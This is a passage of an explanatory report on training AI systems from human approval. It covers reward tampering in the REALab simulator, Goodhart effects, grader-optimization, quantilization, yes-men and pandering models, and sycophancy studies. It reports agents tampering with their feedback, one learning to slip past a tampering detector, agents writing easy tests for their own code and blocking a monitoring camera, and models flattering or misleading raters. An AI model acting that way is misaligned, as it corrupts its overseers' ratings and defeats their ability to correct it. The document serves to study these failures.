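| 0.05 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

If p starts below 0.1, say at 0.05, work scores higher than tampering, and training makes tampering even rarer. If p starts above that threshold, say at 0.2, tampering scores higher and becomes more common. A larger bonus for tampering lowers the threshold. If tampering added 1,000, the method would fail once p exceeded 0.001.

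Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that the method can still work if the system rarely chooses these actions, as it does in the table when p is below 0.1, but leave the proof to others. Much ordinary persuasion is self-aggrandizing in this sense. If the assistant tells Dana that every successful baker lets an AI system sign leases, she may become more willing to let it sign leases without forming a higher opinion of its accounts.

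Even when tampering raises all ratings equally, a careless implementation can fail. Uesato and colleagues also tested Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's score. Suppose p is 0.9 for half the steps and 0.1 for the other half. Most queries about tampering then come from the first half, when the app is usually inflating ratings, and most queries about work come from the second. The unweighted averages are 8.2 for tampering and 2.8 for work. Giving more weight to rarely queried actions corrects this, and the averages become 5 for tampering and 6 for work.

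They ran this example, with ratings of 1 and 0 and a bonus of 10, 100 times for each method. The corrected version of Q-learning preferred honest work on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs. Q-learning did so in 15 runs without the correction and in no runs without decoupling.

They then compared the weight-update method with and without decoupling on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten states and four actions. A run succeeded if the agent earned at least 80% of the reward that the simulated overseer's own policy earned. The decoupled agent succeeded on all 1,000 problems, and the agent without decoupling succeeded on 35%.

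### Ratings made of blocks

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulator in which an agent can physically tamper with its feedback. The agent collects apples in a three-dimensional room that also contains pairs of blocks that store its feedback. The distance between the two blocks in a pair represents the current rating, so the agent can change the rating by pushing or carrying a block. Moving one block affects only the next reading, while moving the other, the base block, also shifts every later reading. The simulator can therefore represent both an altered record and a lasting change in an overseer.

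In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points is behind a door, which the agent opens by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. The approval ratings came from a neural network that had already learned the task from rewards the agent couldn't alter. Its ratings did not specifically penalize tampering.

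Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, weight updates | 18% | 13.4 |
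| Decoupled approval, weight updates | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows how often an agent disturbs the blocks when it has nothing to gain from doing so. The better decoupled agent matched that rate. Short-sighted approval alone prevented most of the tampering, because agents trained with it didn't go looking for the blocks. They gathered apples until they happened to come near a block, then picked it up or threw it. Decoupling removed their incentive to do even that. Each figure averages only two training runs, but the approval agents' tampering rates varied by less than 3% between runs, much less than the drop from decoupling.

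The detector failed even though it had caught every tampering episode when the researchers tested it on another agent. It subtracted points for suspected tampering and ended the episode if it estimated the probability of tampering at more than 50%. By training against the detector, the agent learned to tamper in a way the detector missed, spinning between the two blocks and nudging each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without triggering the cutoff.

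In a second task, Uesato and colleagues used an overseer that did penalize tampering. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to tampering in 68% of episodes, compared with 1% to 3% for every approval method, with or without decoupling. Decoupling therefore matters most when the overseer can't recognize tampering and the opportunity to tamper is close to the agent's normal route. That combination could be common for an assistant whose actions are whole tasks, since a single instruction such as "reorganize my files" might start a long series of steps that includes changing the ratings.

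The blocks are a crude model of a person. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can use them to shift all later ratings by a constant amount, or to change the current one, but not to raise ratings permanently for particular actions. The experiments therefore don't test a lasting form of the self-favouring influence that breaks the proof. An agent can also collect every apple without knowing that the blocks exist, whereas Dana's assistant has to talk to the person who rates it to do its job. The researchers had to place the blocks close enough for agents to discover tampering at all.

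Training took about 100 million steps, far more than a human overseer could rate. Decoupling also makes each rating harder to give. Dana would have to imagine what would have happened if the assistant had rewritten the price list, while looking at the newsletter it sent instead.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) treats decoupled approval as one way to remove an agent's incentive to control a "delicate" part of the world, such as the process that produces its rewards. Removing the incentive is enough only if that part is also stable, so that an agent with no incentive to control it won't disrupt it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues consider decoupled approval similar to MONA but think it relies on stronger assumptions.

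### The overseer still has to read the proposal

Decoupling separates the rating of k from the effects of carrying out a. It can't separate the rating of k from the description of k, because the overseer has to know what she is rating. Let m(k) be the amount by which reading the description raises her rating above the one she would give after careful thought. The recorded rating is then

d = V(k) + c(s′) + m(k)

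The term c(s′) still cancels out of the average update, but m(k) varies with the query, just as V(k) does, and so it stays.

Suppose the assistant can propose a lease on a second shop in two ways. Dana rates a plain summary of the terms 0.3, the same rating she would give the lease after an afternoon's thought. She rates a proposal that opens with a picture of her name above the new door 0.9. Training will still favour the proposal with the picture, however independently the assistant draws its queries.

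Rating actions in advance doesn't help either, because Dana reads the proposal before she rates it. Demski's remedy has the same gap. The present Dana will reject a plan to brainwash her next month if she understands it, but a proposal can change her mind as she reads it, before she gives her verdict. Christiano acknowledges that some AI safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker. He notes that the incentive operates only when the system shows its actions to a person, so a system that mostly acts on predicted ratings has fewer chances to act on it. But the predictions come from ratings that people gave after reading what they were rating.

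Dana could ask her accountant to describe each proposal, so that the assistant no longer controls the wording. If she used a second AI system instead, its developers would have to avoid training it on her ratings, or it would learn to write persuasive summaries too. In either case, the assistant would still choose which proposals to send, and it could favour those that look better than they are even when described honestly.

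## Searching for the highest rating when the rater makes mistakes

Suppose Dana's accountant describes every plan honestly and Dana rates each one as carefully as she can. She will still overrate some and underrate others, so if her assistant picks the plan with the highest rating, it will probably pick one she overrated.

Her rating has two parts:

rating = quality + error

Suppose her errors average zero and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. If all the plans are equally good, the winner is simply the plan with the largest error. If quality varies as much as her errors do, half of the winner's lead over the average plan is real:

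| Plans compared | Error in the winner's rating, if all plans are equally good | Winner's real lead, if quality varies too | Error in the winner's rating, if quality varies too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

A wider search still pays when quality varies, because the best-rated of a million plans really is better than the best-rated of ten. But Dana may give up something better to get it. Suppose she knows from experience that her flour supplier is 3 points above average. The best-rated of 1,000 new suppliers gets about 4.6, so her assistant switches, although the new supplier's expected lead is only 2.3. Dana could prevent this by halving the lead of any supplier she knows only from a description. In general, the real share of the lead is

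variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

If her errors were spread three times as widely as quality, only a tenth of the lead would be real. An approval-directed agent also makes mistakes when it predicts her ratings, and its search also favours actions whose ratings it overestimates.

### When a few errors are enormous

Halving the lead works because very large errors are rare when errors are normally distributed. Suppose instead that the chance of Dana overrating a plan by more than x points is 1/x³. She then overrates one plan in 1,000 by more than 10 points and one in a million by more than 100. Among a million plans, the largest error is typically around 100 points, while the best plan's quality is 4.9 points above average. The highest-rated plan is almost always the one with the largest error, and on average it is barely better than a plan picked at random.

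Errors like these have a heavy tail, which means that extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider what happens when an agent accepts only plans rated above some threshold t. They prove that as t rises, the average quality of the accepted plans tends towards the average of all plans, if:

- quality and error are independent
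- quality has a finite average
- the error is "subexponential", which roughly means that when two errors add up to a huge total, one of them is almost always huge by itself
- quality has a sufficiently lighter tail: for some p > 1, t<sup>p</sup> × P(quality > t) ÷ P(error > t) tends to 0

The name refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If error and quality are still independent, but the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead rises without limit as t rises.

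Independence between error and quality matters as much as the tails of their distributions. Kwa and colleagues describe a rater who makes errors only about plans within one standard deviation of average quality. These errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet as the rating threshold rises, nearly all the plans that pass it are middling ones with a large error.

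Developers who train language models on ratings usually add a penalty for departing from the original model, to keep to answers that they can score reliably. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, the average over the trained model's answers of

log (probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the original model)

With errors that follow the 1/x³ rule, this penalty offers little protection. Suppose that after training, 1% of the model's answers are overrated by more than 1,000 points. Its average rating rises by about 15, and the divergence is about 0.15. If instead one answer in 100,000 is overrated by more than a million points, the average rating also rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever ratings are heavy-tailed, some model achieves an arbitrarily high average rating with an arbitrarily small divergence. If quality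 is light-tailed, such a model is hardly better than the original. The proof doesn't require error and quality to be independent.

It shows that such models exist, but not that training would produce them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The larger, with 7 billion parameters, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a language model. A targeted search for high-scoring strings found none worth exploiting. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, with a divergence of about 13. But they could try only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality weren't independent in earlier experiments where answers got worse when training pushed scores too high.

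A scale from 0 to 1, like Dana's, rules out enormous errors in the rating, but it doesn't limit how many bad plans get the top rating. If one plan in 10,000 deserves a 1 and one in 1,000 gets a 1 by mistake, ten out of eleven top-rated plans are mistakes. The scale doesn't limit the damage either, since a plan that Dana wrongly rates 1 could bankrupt her. Kwa and colleagues give the related example of a stock-trading agent with capped rewards, which would have no incentive to limit the size of a huge loss.

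### An agent that looks for the mistakes

Selection favours overrated plans even if the agent isn't looking for them. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that an intelligent agent that aims for a high rating would look for them. He called this "grader-optimization", meaning aiming for a high output from an evaluator instead of for the thing evaluated.

Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school and can choose what he will care about. "Evaluation-child" cares about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard, so he benefits from finding behaviour she would overrate. "Value-child" cares about working hard. When his friends start talking about a video game, he walks away because he expects he would otherwise daydream in maths class. He also compares plans, but a plan that merely looked like hard work wouldn't give him what he wants. Value-child isn't trying to fool himself,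 though Turner accepts that other people could still fool him.

Grader-optimization doesn't require tampering. The evaluator could be an imaginary Albert Einstein who thinks about each plan for a while. The agent can't bribe him or rewire his brain, but it can search for a plan he would misjudge.

Turner concluded that his argument rules out approval-directed agents with a rich set of possible actions. If an action can be anything described in three paragraphs of English, he expected some actions to exploit the overseer's blind spots and a smart agent to find them. Even if only ten words were plausible at each point, there would be 10<sup>200</sup> descriptions of 200 words. If the overseer's errors were normally distributed, the largest error among that many would be about 30 standard deviations, and nobody has evidence of how a person's errors behave at such extremes. Turner thought the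 problem would be manageable if the agent had only a few possible actions.

He personally estimated a chance of about 95% that developers would not train an evaluator able to withstand an agent as intelligent as itself, and about 90% even if the evaluator was reasonably smarter than the agent. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

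### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah thought anyone proposing such an agent had to take this argument seriously, but he asked how the mother would produce value-child. She might instead get a boy who values *challenging* work, and so takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, a developer who wants an AI system to value diamonds might mistakenly reward it for producing a picture of diamonds. The system could then come to value pictures of diamonds and use all its intelligence to make them.

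Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. Someone who loves pink diamonds and someone who loves white ones would both make diamonds, but a single badly overrated plan can ruin a grader-optimizer. Shah answered that wrong values can be just as disastrous, since a system that had learned to value pretty, transparent rocks might fill the universe with quartz.

Another participant argued that grader-optimization requires developers both to make the agent care about the evaluator's output and to build an evaluator that the agent can't exploit, whereas value-child only requires them to instil the right value. Shah thought both approaches depended on judging the agent's plans accurately, because developers who can't do this will reward the wrong things and instil the wrong values. On this view, developers who can judge plans accurately already have a robust evaluator.

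He admitted this was a loose argument, since an 80% solution might be enough to instil values, while an evaluator might need to be more than 99% of the way there. Such a gap is plausible because training on many ratings averages out random errors, whereas searching for the highest rating picks out the largest errors. But both approaches fail if Dana consistently mistakes pictures for diamonds.

Shah also saw an advantage in using evaluators when people don't yet know what they want. If people are unsure whether they want diamonds or sapphires, an evaluator can give its highest rating to a plan that helps them decide, while a developer who instils a value has to choose one of the two first.

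Turner still wanted researchers to give up on agents that aim at high ratings, and Shah still thought it unclear which approach was better. Shah also said he couldn't tell from Turner's definition which systems counted as grader-optimizers, and Turner admitted some confusion about the exact boundary. But they agreed that training a system on people's ratings need not produce a grader-optimizer, because the system may come to value the things that earned high ratings. Such a system would avoid Turner's objection, but it wouldn't be approval-directed, so we could no longer rely on Christiano's argument that it will shut down when its overseer prefers that.

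### An agent that is approval-directed on the inside

Christiano's design on Arbital, which also uses the overseer's approval to guide each internal step, removes the motive that Turner describes, if developers can build it. But choosing the highest-rated option still favors options that are rated too high. Dana would approve of comparing 1,000 suppliers because a wide search does find better ones, yet half of the winner's lead would still be error. She could approve of comparing only ten, which would reduce the error from 2.3 points to 1.1 but reduce the real lead by the same amount.

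Dana can also misjudge the internal steps. Suppose one search method tends to find plans she overrates, while another finds plans that are as good as they look. The first may seem more successful to her, so she may rate it more highly. Her assistant would then use the method that exploits her mistakes, although neither of them intended this.

### Choosing at random from the top tenth

An agent can also search less hard. Ryan Carey, who worried that a search for the highest score would lead to unfamiliar actions, contrasted it with sampling from the actions people ordinarily take, as in quantilization. Jessica Taylor proposed that method in 2015 while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. A quantilizer works as follows:

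1. Start with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as how likely a human manager is to take each one.
2. Sort the actions by their predicted rating.
3. Keep the top fraction q of the distribution.
4. Pick an action from that fraction at random, in proportion to the original probabilities.

Keeping only a fraction q multiplies the probabilities of the remaining actions by 1/q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so

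expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of an ordinary action

This holds for any kind of harm, as long as no action has negative harm. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the things bakery managers ordinarily do is a hidden disaster that costs $100,000, an average of $10 per action. Suppose also that each standard deviation of quality is worth $200 to Dana, and that her errors are normal and as widely spread as quality. In the worst case, she gives the disasters her highest ratings:

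| How the assistant chooses | Average gain from better quality | Expected harm in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Any ordinary action at random | $0 | $10 |
| Random action from the top 10% | $250 | $100 |
| Random action from the top 1% | $380 | $1,000 |
| The highest-rated of a million | $690 | $100,000 |

Only the top 10% leaves Dana better off in the worst case.

Quantilization also prevents the exploit that gets around the KL penalty. The model that gave answers overrated by a million points once in every 100,000 tries had made those answers 10<sup>13</sup> times as likely as before. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% can't make any answer more than 100 times as likely. If errors are heavy-tailed, its answers may be little better than ordinary ones, but the limit on expected harm still holds.

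The guarantee is only as good as the distribution of ordinary actions. It also weakens when decisions combine. If an assistant picks from the top 1% of actions for each of two decisions, a harmful pair of actions can become 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely. Taylor imagines an AI system that buys or sells one share every minute, while another computer records each choice as a 0 or a 1 and eventually runs the record as a program. Each trade is ordinary, but the record of a million trades could be the program for a dangerous AI system. Dana's assistant could similarly gather its permissions through a series of requests that each look ordinary.

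Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested quantilization in three simulated tasks with a misleading score. In one, a one-legged robot should hop forward but gets points for leaning forward. An agent trained to maximize the points leaned over and fell. In a pinball game, a maximizing agent trapped the ball between two bumpers and scored indefinitely. Carey's quantilizers instead imitated the highest-scoring fraction of human attempts.

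The quantilizers did better than the maximizing agents on all three tasks, as measured by what the designer really wanted. For the hopping robot, imitating the top 1% of human attempts also worked much better than imitating all of them. In pinball and in a task about driving a car over a hill, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitating all the attempts.

Carey also proves that quantilization gives the best guarantee if the score can greatly overstate an action's value but can understate it only by a limited amount. If the score can be wrong without limit in both directions, only plain imitation has any guarantee. Of the three tasks, only pinball met the condition for quantilization.

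## Yes-men and pandering in human institutions

Employees and elected officials also make decisions that someone less well informed will judge. Economists and political scientists have studied how employees and officials win that person's approval, and several of the results would apply to a machine too.

### The yes-man model

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considers firms where a worker's pay depends on a supervisor's subjective opinion of his performance. The worker investigates a question that matters to the firm, and the supervisor compares his report with some information of her own. If he has an idea of what she thinks, he will shade his report towards it.

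Suppose Dana has a human employee, Sam, who estimates how many loaves she will sell at Saturday's market. Three numbers matter:

- w, Sam's own estimate, based on counting customers
- m, Dana's estimate
- h, Sam's impression of Dana's estimate, based on a remark she made

Both w and m equal the true demand plus an error, and h equals m plus an error. The three errors are independent. Dana pays Sam before Saturday, so she can only compare his report with m, and his bonus shrinks with the square of the gap. Sam therefore does best to report his best guess of m. If he knows nothing else about demand, that guess is

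report = (1 − k) × w + k × h

k = (σ<sub>w</sub>² + σ<sub>m</sub>²) ÷ (σ<sub>w</sub>² + σ<sub>m</sub>² + σ<sub>h</sub>²)

where each σ is the standard deviation of that number's error. If all three are 10 loaves, k is 2/3. When Sam's count points to 120 loaves and Dana's remark suggests 90, he reports 100.

Suppose Dana's estimate really is 90. If Sam had reported honestly, she would have baked 105 loaves, the average of 120 and 90. If she takes his actual report at face value, she bakes 95. If she knows his formula, she can try to undo the shading by calculating 3 × 100 − 2 × 90 = 120. This works here because Sam judged her estimate correctly, but whenever he misjudges it by 10 loaves, her calculation is off by another 20. The typical error in what she learns from him rises from 10 loaves to about 22.

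The better Sam can read Dana, the less he tells her and the less he gains from counting customers:

| Typical error in Sam's impression of Dana's estimate | Weight he gives it (k) | His report | How much counting reduces his expected squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 loaves | 0.33 | 110 | 267 |
| 10 loaves | 0.67 | 100 | 33 |
| 5 loaves | 0.89 | 93 | 3 |
| 0 loaves | 1 | 90 | 0 |

If Dana rated its reports by how well they matched her own opinion, an approval-directed agent would be near the bottom of this table, because it works entirely by predicting her judgement.

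A bigger bonus would make Sam's report less honest. Suppose Sam dislikes misreporting, and a gap between his report and his own count of 120 bothers him as much as losing a small bonus because his report is equally far from Dana's estimate of 100. He then reports 110. If Dana triples the bonus, he reports 105. If she abolishes it, he reports 120, but he no longer has a financial reason to count customers. Prendergast shows that a firm may prefer to forgo incentive pay to get honest reports, and that yes-men are likely to make firms more centralized.

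Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) reply in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. To see how this might work, suppose Dana asks Sam for his count and his impression of her estimate. She combines the two numbers with weights of 1/3 and 2/3, and pays him more the closer the result is to her estimate. Sam can't earn more by lying about either number, although he loses nothing by telling two lies that cancel out. Dana also has to know the right weights, which depend on how accurate each of them is.

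Advisers can distort their advice even when they aren't rewarded for agreeing. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), an adviser wants the best project for his client but ignores what she would gain by rejecting them all. He sometimes recommends a project that looks better to her when another would be better for both of them. Dana's assistant could do the same if it were rated only when she accepted one of its proposals.

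### Choosing the popular policy

In 2001, Kenneth Shotts, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors defined pandering as carrying out a policy that voters think is best for them when the official knows that another is better. Snyder (2011) describes one of their examples. In 1950, Earl Warren, the governor of California, faced a difficult re-election campaign and proposed that all state employees swear they were not Communists. Seven months earlier, he had denounced a similar oath for university staff. According to Shotts, Warren's later writings show that he knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably be ineffective.

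In later work with Scott Ashworth, Shotts found that voters can reasonably apply a double standard. They re-elect an official who makes the popular choice unless events prove it wrong, but they re-elect one who makes the unpopular choice only if events prove it right. Let r be the probability, in the official's opinion, that the unpopular policy is right, and q the probability that voters find out before the election. Then:

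chance of re-election after the popular choice = 1 − q × r

chance of re-election after the unpopular choice = q × r

Suppose an official is 90% sure that the unpopular policy is right, but thinks voters have only a 30% chance of finding out in time. Her chance of re-election is 73% if she panders and 27% if she doesn't. If she cares only about re-election, she will pander unless she thinks voters have more than a 56% chance of finding out in time.

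Shotts and Brandice Canes-Wrone also studied 235 budget proposals by American presidents between 1972 and 1999. Presidents with approval ratings well above or below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions, according to Newswise. This fits the theory, because a president who is almost certain to win or lose has little to gain by pandering.

Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, ask when the public would do better with an official it can't remove. Their official makes two decisions, one before an election and one after. The popular choice is right with probability p. The official knows which choice is right, but she shares the public's interests only with probability π, and otherwise prefers the wrong choice. A "judge" keeps her job whatever she does, while a "politician" must win the election. If p is 0.6 and π is 0.8, the expected number of right decisions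 is:

| Who decides | Formula | Right decisions out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 2p | 1.20 |
| A judge | 2π | 1.60 |
| A politician who cares most about staying in office, when voters learn nothing before the election | p + π | 1.40 |
| A politician who cares most about making her own choice, when voters learn nothing before the election | π × (1 + π + 2p(1 − π)) | 1.63 |
| A politician who cares most about staying in office, when voters are likely enough to learn the result | 1 + π | 1.80 |

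The politician in the third row makes the popular choice whether or not it is right, so voters don't benefit from her knowledge or learn anything about her motives. A judge does better whenever π is greater than p. But the politician makes the right first choice if voters are likely enough to discover the truth. If staying in office is worth twice as much to her as making her own choice, a slightly greater than 50% chance of discovery is enough.

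Judges also have an advantage on technical questions, where finding the right answer takes effort. A politician who might lose her job by acting on the answer has less reason to look for it, and may spend money on opinion polls instead.

A goal-directed AI system that nobody can switch off resembles the judge. The case for judges depends on π being high, and for such a system, π is the probability that its designers gave it the right goal. If they probably gave it the wrong one, the public is safer relying on its own imperfect opinion.

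Maskin and Tirole cite some evidence that accountability changes decisions. In 2003, Besley and Payne found that workers filed more employment-discrimination charges in American states where judges face re-election. They attributed this to incentives, since judges who must win votes are likely to award damages more generously. Among states that appoint their judges, those with lifetime appointments had the fewest charges. These findings suggest that elected judges respond to voters, but don't show which judges decide cases better.

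### Watching the action or the result

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, asks whether observing an agent's actions can harm his employer. In the model, the agent wants the employer to think he is able, because able agents keep their jobs. Neither knows in advance whether he is.

A version of Prat's example has Dana hire a buyer, Nora, who must decide each season whether to buy flour early or wait. Prices rise half the time, and half of all buyers are good. A good buyer always recognizes a coming rise but can only guess when prices are about to fall. A poor buyer always guesses. If Nora follows her own judgement and Dana sees both her choice and what prices did, Dana will draw these conclusions:

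| Nora's choice | Prices | Probability that Nora is a good buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Bought early | Rose | 2/3 |
| Bought early | Fell | 1/2 |
| Waited | Rose | 0 |
| Waited | Fell | 1/2 |

Buying early never makes Nora look worse than waiting, and it makes her look much better if prices rise. So she will buy early even when she expects prices to fall. Her choice is then right only 50% of the time, and Dana learns nothing about her ability.

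Now suppose Dana sees only whether the choice was right. A right choice raises her estimate of the probability that Nora is good to 3/5, and a wrong one lowers it to 2/5. Nora therefore does best by being right as often as possible, so she follows her own judgement. Her choices are right 62.5% of the time, and Dana learns something about whether she is good.

Seeing the action isn't always harmful. If good buyers could also recognize at least 75% of coming falls, waiting would no longer look so bad. Nora would follow her judgement even with Dana watching, and Dana could then judge her ability more accurately from both the choice and the result. Prat proves that the employer should hide the action from herself only when one choice is such good news about the agent's ability that agents would make it regardless of what they know. But once Nora has acted, Dana will always want to look, so she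 has to commit in advance not to.

Dana also has to be able to see the results. Nora's only reason not to buy early every time is the risk that Dana will find out Nora was wrong. The less likely Dana is to see the result, the less of Nora's action she can safely watch.

### Which assumptions carry over to an AI system

Prat's result is a challenge to anyone who wants to rate an AI system's actions, because it shows that a closer look at the actions can make them worse. It depends on several assumptions, and some of them fail for a system that cares only about its current rating:

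| Assumption | Does it hold for such a system? |
|---|---|
| The agent knows something the overseer doesn't | Often, and more so as systems improve |
| The agent wants the overseer to think it is able | No, unless the rating itself depends on how able it seems |
| The employer can't tie the agent's pay to results | No, because a designer can base a reward on anything she can measure |
| The employer can learn about the agent's ability only from this work | No, because developers can test copies on questions with known answers |
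| One choice looks cleverer than the other in advance | Only if the overseer rates actions by how clever they look |

A system without a career can still face similar pressure. Developers keep and build on models that seem capable, and replace the others. This could favour models that make choices that look impressive, even if none of them has the goal of surviving. An overseer who asks herself "Is this what a clever assistant would do?" also creates the same incentive within a single rating.

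The yes-man model is a more direct challenge because in it Sam has no career and slants a single report for a single payment. The model requires only that Dana's opinion determines the reward and that Sam can partly predict it. An AI system could avoid the problem by showing Dana its evidence, since her estimate would then move towards the truth before she gave her rating. Sam could do the same if he could take Dana to the market to count the customers herself.

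Prat's preference for results over actions also depends on Dana's record of the results being correct. Judging an agent by results is safer when the agent can't influence how those results look. Nora can't make prices rise, but in the DeepMind experiments on short-sighted training, agents trained on later results wrote easy tests for their own code and blocked the camera that was monitoring them.

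### Flattery of chief executives

Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, studied how approval-seeking affects the person whose approval is sought. They surveyed 451 chief executives of American companies and 3,135 managers and directors who dealt with them. Most of these managers and directors didn't work for the executive they flattered, but earlier research had found that flattering a chief executive made him more likely to recommend the flatterer for a seat on another company's board.

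On average, each manager or director exaggerated a compliment about the executive's grasp of strategy 3.64 times a year. They also agreed with an opinion they didn't fully share 3.31 times a year, much as chatbots often agree with their users. Park and colleagues measured overconfidence by comparing each executive's rating of his own judgement and leadership with the average rating his colleagues gave him in the survey. They then followed the companies for several years and found a chain of associations:

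1. Executives who received more flattery were more overconfident.
2. Overconfident executives were less likely to change strategy when their company was doing badly.
3. Companies that didn't change strategy continued to do worse.
4. Boards were more likely to dismiss the executives of those companies.

At companies with poor results, an increase of one standard deviation in flattery raised the likelihood of dismissal by 64%.

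Executives who received more flattery heard about as much bad news from colleagues as other executives did, but they seem to have drawn the wrong conclusions from it. If flattery from AI systems has the same effect, an assistant that reports the facts honestly can still mislead an overseer by praising her judgement.

The study was a survey, so it can't rule out every other explanation. Park and colleagues controlled for many of them, including press coverage, company size and what colleagues really thought of the executive's ability. For 313 executives, they could also control for overconfidence a year earlier, and the results held. But they excluded executives who left within three years of the survey, and the link to dismissal depends on several estimated steps.

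Flattery was also a poor sign of loyalty. The Daily Herald's *Bosses, be warned* describes a later study in which managers who flattered their chief executive more were also more likely to admit criticizing him to journalists. Westphal's explanation is that people find it demeaning to flatter the boss and come to resent him. An AI system's agreement would be equally weak evidence that it had found nothing to criticize, even if it felt no resentment.

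### Remedies and the evidence for them

Dana can ask Sam for his estimate before he has any idea of hers. The model implies that he then earns most by reporting his own count, because he has no impression of her estimate to match. This takes almost no effort, but it works only if Sam can't guess Dana's views from years of working with her.

A leader can also ask people who have no reason to please her. Park and colleagues found that chief executives changed strategy more if they had sought advice from people who weren't their friends or who had a different professional background. But McDonald and Westphal (2003) argue that poor results can lead executives to seek more advice from friends and people like themselves, and less from others. A company may therefore need a rule that requires outside advice, because its leader may seek less of it when results are poor, which is when it would help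 most.

Governments use independent evaluators such as the United States Government Accountability Office. Maskin and Tirole suggest that these evaluators should not be elected, since they might then pander too. Evaluators also make mistakes. In Ashworth and Shotts's model, as described by Snyder, media commentary usually reduces pandering, but an official with a good unpopular policy may abandon it for fear of mistaken criticism. A "yes-man" press that criticizes only the clearest errors can then work better, because the official is free to act on what she knows. For AI oversight, this suggests that a second reviewer who often objects to good but surprising actions could make the system more conventional.

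**Anonymous review.** If Dana can't tell whose advice she is reading, nobody can build a reputation by telling her what she wants to hear. The United States Supreme Court made a similar argument in 1974, when it defended letting presidents keep some advice confidential on the grounds that people who expect their remarks to become public may be less candid. Prat also cites a model by Avery and Meyer in which tracking an adviser's past recommendations can make the advice worse without revealing more about the adviser.

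A 1992 comparison found that American pension funds earned lower returns than mutual funds, although professional investors watched the pension funds more closely. Pension clients typically discuss strategy with a fund's managers before investing, while mutual fund clients look mainly at yearly returns. Prat considers this consistent with the theory, but the evidence is only suggestive because the two kinds of fund may differ in other ways.

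Anonymity doesn't remove every reason to pander. In *Individual accountability, collective decision-making*, politicians deliberate in private but answer to voters for the policy they choose. Under some conditions, they still misrepresent their evidence to persuade colleagues to adopt a popular policy. Similarly, hiding which AI system wrote a report won't stop the system from slanting it if raters still reward reports that agree with them.

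**Delayed evaluation.** An overseer can wait for a decision's results before evaluating it. More than 30 countries have open-government codes, and all of them allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding. Sweden, for example, gives citizens no right to information about a decision until the government has carried it out. These codes show that the practice is common, but not that it improves decisions.

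In *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, Maskin and Tirole model an official who can win votes by spending on interest groups. If voters can't see how this affects the deficit, she spends more than an official who doesn't face re-election. If they can see the deficit but don't know how inclined she is to spend, she may limit her spending to show that she is careful with money.

Delay also gives an agent time to improve how its work looks. When Prat was writing, American funds had to publish their holdings every six months. Managers could change their holdings just before the date and change them back just after, a practice known as window dressing.

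## What models trained on ratings have learned about their raters

A language model trained on ratings can learn about whoever will judge its work. Since 2023, researchers have measured some of what such models learn.

The evidence concerns only the crudest form of approval. In most of this training, a person scores a finished answer after a quick look, or a program scores it. The resulting model is also not necessarily an approval-directed agent.

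### Flattery and persuasion

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues tested five chatbots for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The chatbots praised a text more if the user claimed to like it, and often gave up a correct answer when the user asked if they were sure. To find a cause, the researchers analysed about 15,000 pairs of answers in which people had chosen the better one. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer they chose.

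Sharma and colleagues also showed that people sometimes prefer a well-written falsehood to the truth, but in that test they had told a model to deceive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary training on ratings would teach a model to mislead people without being told to.

Wen and colleagues trained one model to read a story, choose between two answers to a question about it, and argue for its choice. They trained another to write short programs. Evaluators had 3 minutes to check an answer or 10 minutes to check a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. Automatic substitutes replaced human raters during training. For the questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and another trained on judgements of this task. The programming model was rewarded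 when its program passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with 2.4 simple tests on average.

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts:

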